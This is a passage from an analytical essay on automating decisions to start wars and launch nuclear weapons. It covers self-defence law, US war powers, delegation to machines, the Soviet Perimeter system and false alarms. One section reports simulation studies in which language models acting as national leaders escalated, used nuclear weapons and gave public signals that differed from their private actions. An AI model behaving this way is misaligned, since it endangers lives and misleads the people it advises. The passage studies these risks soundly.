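The response must also be necessary and proportionate. Necessity means the state has no reasonable alternative to force. Proportionality means the way the state fights, and the effects of the fighting, are justifiable as defense against the attack. This proportionality test is separate from the one for a single strike.

The imagined strait operation has a close precedent. In October 1987, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged Kuwaiti tanker, in the Persian Gulf. The following April, a mine badly damaged an American frigate. After each incident, the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms and claimed self-defence. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment. It found too little proof that Iran had fired the missile or laid the mine. It also doubted that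 attacking the platforms was necessary, partly because the United States had never complained to Iran about their military use. Finally, it judged the April operation disproportionate to the mining, which had damaged one warship and killed nobody.

Better software might have helped with the first of those findings, for instance by tracing the missile to its launch site. It could have helped much less in judging whether a complaint to Tehran would have worked, or how large a response one damaged frigate justified. Roscini similarly thinks AI can perhaps help to identify incoming attacks, but that necessity and proportionality are too abstract and context-dependent to translate easily into code. Even if programmers managed it, he expects as many problems as advantages.

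His argument is strongest when leaders have days to decide, because they can still try diplomacy. It is weaker when missiles are already in the air and the only question is whether to shoot them down. Necessity is then fairly obvious, and a machine may apply the test well enough. Whether to bomb the country that launched them is a separate decision, which can often wait until a person can make it.

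### Who may order it in the United States

The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and control of government spending, and makes the president commander in chief. An early draft let Congress "make" war. The framers changed the verb to "declare", which, according to James Madison's notes, left the president free to repel sudden attacks. An automated system that shoots down incoming missiles clearly fits within that exception, but one that starts a campaign against the country that fired them may not.

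After the Vietnam War, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution, which generally requires the president to end "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress approves them. Presidents have found ways around this limit. In 1999, Bill Clinton ordered air strikes over Kosovo that lasted 78 days. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018) reports that the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on authorising the strikes and rejected a declaration of war by 427 to 2. The administration later argued that Congress had approved the campaign by funding it.

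In 2011, Barack Obama's lawyers argued that the American operation in Libya was too limited to count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. According to *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, unmanned weapons and hired contractors make this argument easier, since both reduce the official casualty count. On that reasoning, a president could fight a long war with machines without needing a congressional vote. Congress could close this gap by defining hostilities by the force the United States uses instead of the danger to its troops.

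The president may also delegate some decisions. Section 301 of Title 3 of the U.S. Code lets the president delegate functions "vested in the President by law" to the head of a department or agency, or to another of its officials whose post requires Senate confirmation. The delegation must be in writing and appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president can revoke it at any time and remains responsible for what the official does.

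Software is neither a department head nor a confirmed official, so section 301 does not authorize the president to delegate a war decision to it. Such a delegation might still be legal. The next section of the same title preserves any inherent right the president has to delegate, and government lawyers could argue that the power to command comes from the Constitution and is not governed by the statute. A president could also delegate to the secretary of defense, who would then switch the system on. Courts have rarely been willing to decide such disputes, so a practical limit would probably have to come from Congress.

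### Deeks's argument about delegation to machines

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and co-author of the 2018 paper on machine learning, addressed this problem in her 2024 article *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*. UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor* combines her abstract with an interview. Deeks argues that hypersonic missiles and other very fast attacks, which some call "hyperwar", may leave leaders so little time that states come to regard autonomous responses as necessary. If an autonomous system uses force against another state, it takes a step that the leader would otherwise have had to decide on. By deploying the system, the leader may in effect have delegated the decision to start a war.

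Countries already have laws and customs about when a leader may delegate the use of force. Deeks separates whether a leader may legally delegate it from whether doing so is wise. She wants any government planning an automated system for this purpose to answer both questions before deploying it.

Deeks's worries come from delegations to people. Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the military carry out offensive cyber operations without their approval. In the interview, she warns that such delegations can weaken civilian command, produce actions the president did not intend, and hide who made a decision. Her longer article, *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, adds that lower officials are generally less sensitive to the full range of foreign policy concerns, and that presidents have sometimes resisted even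 reasonable-looking limits on delegating decisions that could lead to war.

Deeks wants Congress to legislate for strong oversight. The longer article finds that Congress, and sometimes even the president, does not know about every existing delegation, and proposes ways to make them known. That seems a sensible first step, because Congress can hardly debate whether a machine should have a power without knowing who has that power now.

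Switching on a defensive system is less clearly delegation. A president who orders a system to fire at any missile within 20 km of an American ship has arguably made the decision already, and the machine only checks whether the condition is met. American commanders have also long had authority to start using force in defense of their units without a presidential order. But if the instruction is to respond to "hostile acts" as the situation requires, the software has to determine what counts as a hostile act and how to respond, and Deeks's term "delegation" fits much better.

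Her three worries also apply unevenly to machines. Software that follows the president's rules exactly might strengthen civilian command, since a general has less room to depart from them. But power would then shift towards whoever turns the rules into code and chooses the training data, often a contractor the public has never heard of. That makes it harder to identify the real decision-maker. The machine also can't hold the authority and decline to use it, as a human delegate can.

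### A response that leaders authorised in advance

Phalanx shoots at threats approaching the ship but does not attack whoever launched them. Deeks and colleagues foresee systems that could also launch counter-attacks, perhaps drawing on the whole of a country's armed forces. Such systems are most likely to appear in cyber defence. As far as they knew in 2018, most cyber defences were only protective, for example cutting their connection to outside networks. A government could program them to disable the attacking computers as well. In an interview with UVA Law, Deeks describes a stronger version, in which an attack on military bases automatically triggers implants that the defender had hidden in the attacker's systems, causing physical damage.

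Hackers often work through other people's computers. If an attack appeared to come from a power company in a neutral country, an automatic counterattack could black out a city that had nothing to do with the attack. No leader would have chosen to attack that country, but its government might reasonably see the blackout as an act of war.

Deeks considers the legal consequences of using force by mistake because of an AI system in a policy brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), the report of an Australian research project. The system might be badly trained, or another state might corrupt its data. Deeks thinks a mistaken use of force would probably break international law unless the error was honest and objectively reasonable or the state had another recognised excuse. Careful testing could therefore help a government in court, but it might not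 prevent retaliation. Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. She advises states not to replace people in these decisions unless the machine is more accurate.

People authorized in advance to use a weapon have sometimes chosen not to. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys recounts how American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and thought the ships were trying to kill them. In Leys's account, the submarine had authority to use its nuclear torpedo without asking the Kremlin, but its second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to its use because he did not believe the submarine was under attack. Historians still argue over the details. A program with the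 rule "fire if attacked" might have counted the explosions as an attack.

Leys nevertheless argues that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons could prevent some unintended escalation. A captain who waits too long to fire may lose sailors, as happened on the Stark. An unmanned vessel has no crew to lose, so a government could program it to hold fire and report, even if that means losing the vessel. However, an enemy who discovers this rule could sink such vessels at little risk.

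It is uncertain whether an attack on a machine justifies a lethal response. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) examines Roff's argument that destroying a state's robots is little more than property damage, which does not justify killing. Phillips replies that a state whose robots are attacked may still be defending its territory. This reply is more convincing for robots on a border than for a drone over international waters.

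Phillips is more concerned about authority. In the just war tradition, the body of ethical thought on when war is permissible, only a legitimate political authority may take a country to war. Phillips finds it unclear whether this requirement is met if a state deploys a weapon in peacetime and the weapon starts hostilities with no human involved. A legislature could approve the exact conditions under which the weapon may respond, which would give the response some public authority. But the legislators would be voting on an imagined crisis, and the real one might differ.

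### A recommendation that nobody examines

A machine could also help start a war even if humans formally approve every decision. Roscini distinguishes between software that organises information, software that predicts events, and software that recommends an action. A leader is formally free to reject a recommendation, but Erskine warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without question, which can also leave people less able to use their own judgment over time.

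Acting on a software prediction of an attack seems the most plausible route to an unintended war, because it requires no new weapon or change in the law. Suppose software tells the president that an attack is 90% likely within 12 hours. An adviser who says to wait will be blamed if the attack comes, while one who supports acting on the warning can point to the software if it doesn't. Advisers therefore have an incentive to support acting, even if nobody in the room fully trusts the estimate.

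Governments have acted on false reports of an attack without AI. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a North Vietnamese torpedo attack. Within hours, the commander on the scene reported that many of the contacts looked doubtful and that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain them. He recommended a complete evaluation before any further action. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that night anyway. Three days later, with only two votes against, Congress passed the resolution that he used to expand the war in Vietnam. Historians now generally agree that the attack never happened.

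Software might have improved on this by detecting that the weather was producing false contacts, but it might also have combined the contacts into a single high-confidence figure and left out the commander's doubts. Deeks and colleagues ask whether officials will be willing to overrule a machine, and point out that a state may be unable to explain a decision if it doesn't know why the machine made its recommendation. They add that software designed to explain its output could make the reasons for using force clearer than they are now. For a leader, the most useful explanation would probably identify the evidence the warning depends on, so that someone could check it.

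AI advice need not push towards war. In another brief in Erskine's report, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that it could help leaders notice when an adversary is acting out of fear and when their own moves have caused that fear. They warn against letting AI replace direct contact between leaders, which builds trust in a way that data analysis cannot.

### Two systems that react to each other

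In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, Deeks (2018) quotes a scenario from a New York Times blog. Estonian and Russian soldiers are patrolling their snowy border, each side with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and fires his rifle by accident. The Russian robot classifies the shots as an attack, and in less than a second both robots turn their guns on the soldiers and fire, killing or injuring about a dozen people.

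Nobody on either side chose this, but it is not yet a war. The two governments would still have to decide how to respond, and Estonia could call on its NATO allies. The robots have made that decision harder, because each government has casualties, a recording of the other side firing, and perhaps no way to prove that the first shot was an accident. The scenario becomes more dangerous if the next steps are also automatic, for example if artillery fires on any position that has attacked a patrol.

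Escalation like this can happen even under rules that sound moderate. Suppose each side programs its systems to answer with exactly as much force as they detect, but the sensors on both sides overestimate incoming fire by 20%. Every reply is then 1.2 times as strong as the one before, so the tenth is about 6 times as strong as the first shot (1.2¹⁰) and the twentieth about 38 times as strong. At one reply a day, leaders would have almost three weeks to notice the pattern and stop before the exchange reached that level, but at one reply a second they would have only 20 seconds. If each side instead answered with 70% of the force it detected, every reply would be 0.84 times as strong as the last (0.7 × 1.2), and the exchange would die down by itself.

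Writers on military AI often compare this danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Paul Scharre, who helped write the American directive on autonomous weapons, has used the term "flash war". According to a report by two American financial regulators, a large investor's automatic program began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace tied to trading volume. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Prosecutors later also blamed a trader in London who had placed large deceptive orders, much as an enemy might try to fool a weapon's sensors.

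The comparison explains well how programs that each follow a sensible rule can together produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is a worse guide to what would happen next. An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the main contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. In a war, no one would have the authority to pause both armies or the ability to reverse a missile strike.

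In another respect, the comparison with financial markets exaggerates the danger. Trades take a fraction of a second, while ships, aircraft and troops take hours or days to move, so most military exchanges leave people some time to intervene. Cyber operations and missile defences come closest to the speed of a market. Designers could also build a pause into their own side's systems, for example by requiring a person to approve any reply after the first. This would not need the enemy's consent, but it would make a country slower to respond than an opponent without such a rule.

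Testing might reveal some bad combinations of AI systems in advance. Deeks's policy brief recommends that Australia and its close allies test how their systems interact, including as adversaries. Rivals are unlikely to let each other run such tests, so the most important interaction might first occur in a crisis.

### Language models in charge of simulated states

Researchers have tested how AI models act in the role of a national leader. The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each simulation, copies of the same language model ran eight fictional countries. The experiment tested five models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, an earlier version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each simulation started from a neutral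 situation, an invasion or a cyber attack, and the models chose actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear strikes. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict. They tended to build up their arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed experiment with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The models had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war,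 described in words without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, to imitate an accident, and told only the side that had made the move.

Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine did not. The wins below exclude the games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used at least tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear war |
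|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, both through simulated accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

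GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear campaign on the next, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne says in some footnotes that the model chose all-out war there, but he makes clear in the main text that it did not.

The samples are small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random over its 12 games, all six would have fallen in the deadline games about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the effect of time pressure is hard to isolate. Claude's record is less reassuring than "never" suggests, because 14 appearances without an all-out war, counting both sides of its game against itself, are compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

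The models' written reasoning should also be read with caution, though Payne treats it as direct evidence of how they think. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real strike, then predicted only another threat. This shows that Gemini could describe the danger, but not that the description much affected its forecast.

These games can show little about how a president would behave. Payne did not run the same scenarios with human players, so it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game. A study by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) is more useful for that question because it gave a US–China crisis to both language models and national security experts, though even the experts were playing a game in which nobody would die. As Payne summarises it, the models were significantly more aggressive than the people and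 very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

Payne also had to define success in advance so that his games could have winners, whereas a real leader may have no such definition. By his measure, GPT-5.2 failed completely in the games without a deadline, but a president who lost some territory and avoided nuclear war might have made the right decision.

The results are more informative about AI advisers. If a deadline can change a model's choice this much, an official who tells it that an ultimatum expires on Friday may get a more aggressive recommendation than one who leaves the date out. A government that uses such models could give them the same crisis several times, with and without the deadline, and show the leader every answer. If the recommendations differ, the leader would at least know that the advice depends on the wording of the question.

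## Automation of nuclear launch decisions

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is strategic, but it may have to be made as quickly as a tactical one. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 15 or less. A surprise attack could also kill the leaders before they decided. Fear of both problems brought states closer to automating this decision than any other near the top of the chain of command. The Soviet Union went furthest, with a system for retaliating after its leaders were dead. According to the best accounts, even that system required the leaders to give permission in advance and a few officers in a bunker to carry out the final step.

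### From warning to launch in the United States

Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, this authority comes with the role of commander in chief, and the president does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress. The advisers must transmit the order and carry it out, but they may refuse an unlawful one. General John Hyten, then head of the command that runs the nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal and look for a lawful alternative.

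The president depends on a network that some analysts estimate has 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon is replacing many of them. The table shows how a warning of a missile attack moves through this network.

| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and radars later track the missiles | Operators check the sensors and interpret the signals |
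| Assessment | Computers estimate how many missiles there are and where they will land | Officers judge how confident they are that the attack is real |
| Conference | Secure lines connect the participants | The defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and others brief the president |
| Decision | Very little | The president picks a prepared option, or decides not to launch |
| Authentication | Secure lines carry the codes | The president reads out a personal code, and an officer at the Pentagon checks it |
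| Order | The network carries a short coded message | Officers prepare and send the message |
| Launch | Missile computers hold the target data and run the countdown | Crews compare the message with codes in a safe, then turn their keys |

Every step includes a human action, but few of these actions are decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons. The officer at the Pentagon confirms the speaker's identity but does not judge whether the order is wise. For land-based missiles, two officers in an underground centre confirm that the message is genuine and turn their keys together. Normally a second crew elsewhere has to do the same before the missiles launch, and nobody can recall the missiles after that.

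The president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, according to analysts' estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service. Suppose officers need 5 minutes to detect and assess the attack and 5 more to get everyone on the call, and that authenticating, sending and carrying out the order takes another 10. With these hypothetical figures, the steps take 20 minutes of the missile's 30-minute flight, leaving the president 10. If the missile takes only 15 minutes, it lands 5 minutes before the response could be launched, even if the president decides instantly.

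This deadline is partly a choice, because it applies only if the president wants to launch before the enemy's missiles land. If the president waits, the United States could lose most of its land-based missiles, but its submarines at sea would survive. Some analysts outside the government therefore question whether the country should keep the option of a prompt launch, since the time pressure could lead to an accidental nuclear war.

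The people in the first two rows have already caught serious errors. In November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack reached the live screens of the North American air defence command. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Both times, officers found the mistake by checking with the satellite and radar operators, whose sensors had detected no attack.

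### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them and cut their lines to the missile crews. In the 1970s, their engineers began building Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West. It entered service in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. The Soviets tested it the year before. American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984 and at first saw nothing unusual (Blair 1993). According to later accounts, the first missile carried a radio transmitter whose signal launched the second.

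Most of the public evidence comes from a few insiders, above all Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who visited Perimeter's bunkers in the early 1980s. The journalists David Hoffman and Nicholas Thompson both drew on him in 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reproduces part of Thompson's account. Together, these sources describe the following sequence:

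1. In a crisis, a senior leader switches the system on, which authorises retaliation in advance.
2. Sensors check for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil by measuring light, ground tremors and air pressure.
3. If there seems to have been an explosion, the system checks its links to the General Staff, the military's central headquarters.
4. If the links work and there are no further signs of attack for between 15 minutes and an hour, it assumes that someone in authority is still alive and shuts down.
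5. If the links are dead, it passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker.
6. If the people there decide to launch, command missiles take off and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Blair, by contrast, wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically once the top commanders were dead. The accounts may differ less than they seem to. By Beudot's description, the nuclear missiles could launch even if their own crews had died, so the last stage was automatic at the missile bases, but a person in the bunker could still have made the decision to launch. Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet planners considered and rejected a version with no people in it.

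The evidence for Perimeter's present state is much weaker. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that the system still existed and was on alert. Russia has not published how the current version works, and claims that it now runs on AI or no longer needs a crew are unconfirmed.

The separate conditions would have prevented many errors. In February 2013, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of a large nuclear bomb. It produced a bright flash, a small seismic signal and a shock wave that broke thousands of windows. It would probably not have triggered a launch even if Perimeter had been on, because the lines to Moscow kept working. But one terrorist bomb in Moscow during a crisis could have caused both an explosion and a loss of contact. None of these accounts mentions a sensor that could identify the attacker, so the people in the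 bunker would have been the last chance to avoid retaliating against the wrong country.

It is hard to say how much protection the people on duty provided. Thompson writes that the person on duty might have been a government minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. That person would have had no contact with the leadership and little information beyond the system's report that the country was under attack. A human would still have made the final decision, but the designers had arranged for it to come when that person would have the least reason to refuse.

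Perimeter may also have been meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a Soviet rocket specialist, told Thompson that this was its purpose, according to the extract in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who doubted a warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, because retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true. The system could restrain the leaders despite its secrecy, since they knew about it. But a secret system could not deter the United States, and West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity".

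### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The computers reported that an American missile had launched, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the odds were about even. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the heat of rocket engines. Relations with Washington were very tense, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

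Petrov reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. Invented figures can illustrate how much the small number of missiles lowered the probability of an attack. Suppose that on any given night the chance of a real attack was 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 100. After an alarm, the odds of an attack would be 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If only 1 in 50 real attacks would start with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds would be 25 times lower, at 1 to 250, a probability of about 0.4%.

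A computer could do this calculation instantly, but someone would have had to program it to treat a small attack as suspicious, and nobody seems to have done so. Such a rule would also have been dangerous, because an enemy who learned that the system ignored attacks of fewer than 50 missiles could send 49. Petrov could use what he knew about American strategy without turning it into a rule.

The episode is good evidence that a person can use knowledge a warning system lacks, but it does little to show that people are reliable, because a different officer might have reported an attack. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system well, and he told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. Nobody can know whether he prevented a war. He could not launch anything himself, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to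 pass the warning on, and the leadership might have waited for the radars to confirm it.

The wider record is also short. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who did not launch. Including the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, there are four cases in which people did not launch nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm. If each was a fair and independent test, four successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. Historians can also study this record only because none of the alarms ended in nuclear war.

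### The argument for automatic retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat that a government might have no good reason to carry out. Once an attack has destroyed a country, killing millions of people in the attacker's country will not bring anyone back. An attacker might hope that the surviving leaders would see this and not retaliate, or that no leaders would survive. A machine that retaliates automatically removes both hopes, provided the attacker knows about it.

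The argument for building one depends on how likely retaliation already is. Let *G* be what the attacker gains if nobody retaliates, *D* what it loses if somebody does, and *r* the probability of retaliation. Attacking pays only if

(1 − *r*)*G* > *rD*, or *r* < *G* / (*G* + *D*)

If an attacker would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as it would gain from an unanswered attack, attacking makes sense only when the chance of retaliation is below 1%. An automated launch system that raises this chance from 90% to 99% would add almost nothing to deterrence. The system could matter a great deal if the attacker thought it could otherwise prevent nearly all retaliation, for instance by killing the president before any order went out.

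In a widely noticed article, *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that Russian and Chinese modernisation was shrinking the time that American leaders would have to detect an attack, decide and respond. They thought hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI might make the existing command system too slow for a considered decision. They proposed an AI system that could detect an attack, choose among predetermined responses and direct the forces. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised this as giving AI control over the launch button. That is a fair description of what would happen during an attack, but people would have chosen the possible responses beforehand.

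The proposed system would be more dangerous than Perimeter in one important way. Perimeter had to detect nuclear explosions before it could launch, so Petrov's false alarm would not have set it off. A system designed to respond before the missiles land has to act on a warning alone. It would have to identify false warnings like those of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

Nobody could show by testing that an automatic launch system was reliable enough. Suppose the system halved the yearly chance of a deliberate attack, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It would make nuclear war less likely only if it launched by mistake less than once every 2,000 years on average. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need about 6,000 years of operation without an error. They could simulate those years on a computer, but the simulation would include only situations they had thought of. RSIS's *Global governance of the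 AI nuclear nexus* says there is little real data for training such systems, so one that does well in simulations may fail in use. An enemy might also corrupt the training data so that the system ignored a particular threat.

Automation would solve only part of the time problem. It could save the minutes between detection and launch, but it would not help if a stealthy cruise missile reached Washington before any sensor detected it.

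O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Apart from false alarms, the biggest difficulty is whether to include an off switch. If the president can turn the system off, an attacker may gamble that it is off, or pretend to back down until it is. Without an off switch, the president can't stop the system after discovering an error. Predetermined responses also fit badly with a small or ambiguous attack. After a single missile from an unknown submarine, the president may want to find out who fired it, call Moscow and Beijing, and offer an enemy a way to stop, but a system fast enough to solve Lowther and McGiffin's problem would leave no time for this.

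Britain relies on written orders, rather than an automatic system, in case an attack kills its leaders. Each prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who are to open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. Nobody has published the contents, but the options reportedly include retaliating, holding back, and leaving the choice to the commander. Like an automatic system, a letter can authorise retaliation in advance, but it goes to a person who can take days to establish what happened, because the enemy probably can't find the submarine. A country with such submarines has much less to gain from an automatic system than one whose weapons are all in known places.

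### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises cover different parts of the sequence from warning to launch.

| Commitment | Where people must stay in control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing the president's decision and to carrying it out | Policy, which a president can change |
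| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy in a statute |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | The whole command, control and communications system | Not legally binding |

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the warnings that precede a launch decision. France and Britain have a similar policy, which the General Assembly noted in its 2025 resolution.

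Congress addressed only part of this. According to *Nuclear command and control* on Kris Yotam's wiki, section 1638 provides that AI must not undermine nuclear safeguards, the authentication of messages from commanders, or the principle that executing the president's decisions requires positive human action. The section does not list forbidden systems, set a penalty, or address how the president gets information. But it stays in force when a new administration replaces the previous one's nuclear review.

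On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision, so either country could let software detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response without violating it, as long as a person made the decision. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call China's agreement a valuable first step, with much work left to do.

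The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems using AI will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. The vote on 1 December 2025 was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

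Although the United States, Britain and France had already accepted the principle, they opposed the text, objecting that it ignored the potential benefits of AI in these systems, RSIS reports. Russia thought that nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI. A government can also prefer its own promise to an international demand because it keeps the right to interpret that promise.

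Little changed in 2026. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty on nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October, India told a General Assembly committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This position matches the narrow promise by Biden and Xi, and India could take it without accepting the Assembly's broader demand.

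On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference. The American commitments still seem to be in place, at least publicly.

### AI in early warning and in advice to the president

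A president with sole control of the launch decision can still depend on software for nearly all information about an attack. American warning systems are already partly automatic, though human operators interpret the results, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. In September 2026, a Pentagon unit announced plans for software that combines data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources. Scharre and Depp wrote in June that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, but that work continued on protecting the nuclear command network from cyberattacks.

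Some uses of AI could make an accidental war less likely by giving people reasons to doubt an alarm. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect unusual sensor behavior. The first might have shown that reflections caused the 1983 false alarm, and the second might have identified the faulty chip behind the 1980 one.

A less obvious risk of combining the data is that one software error can make the same false attack appear in both sources. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. If each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if one program processes both streams of data and produces a false attack in both on one day in 10,000, that will happen about once in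 27 years. The officers would still see two sources that agree, but the agreement would be much weaker evidence of a real attack. These rates are invented, but the problem does not depend on the exact figures.

The officers could protect themselves by doing what their predecessors did in 1979 and asking the people at the sensors what they see. That works only if people there still look at the original data. If the Pentagon replaces them with the same software, nobody will be able to give the officers an independent answer.

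Advice to the president is even harder to regulate. Software could rank the prepared options, predict the enemy's next move or estimate the chance that an attack is real as a single percentage. Simulated crises have shown that a deadline can change a language model's choices, and a nuclear warning always comes with a deadline. With less than 10 minutes to decide, a president could hardly examine how the program reached its answer, and might approve the only recommendation given. As with conventional strikes, that approval would be weak evidence that the president controlled the decision.

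The American promise of a human in the loop for "informing" the president might cover such advice, but it does not specify what the human must do. An analyst who reads the program's summary and forwards it might satisfy it. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the general principle into operational safeguards. One safeguard would be to keep satellite and radar assessments separate until an officer has compared them. Another would be to assign one adviser on the call to tell the president how the warning could be wrong, including which sensors had not confirmed it. That explanation might take one of the president's 10 minutes.

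## A human commander in chief over automated ranks

An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but officers still have to check the order, send it and turn the keys. In a more automated military, machines might do the work of every rank below the president, in conventional as well as nuclear war. An elected person would still be in command, but whether this is a reasonable compromise between human control and speed depends on what the people in the middle of the chain do today.

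### What the intermediate ranks do

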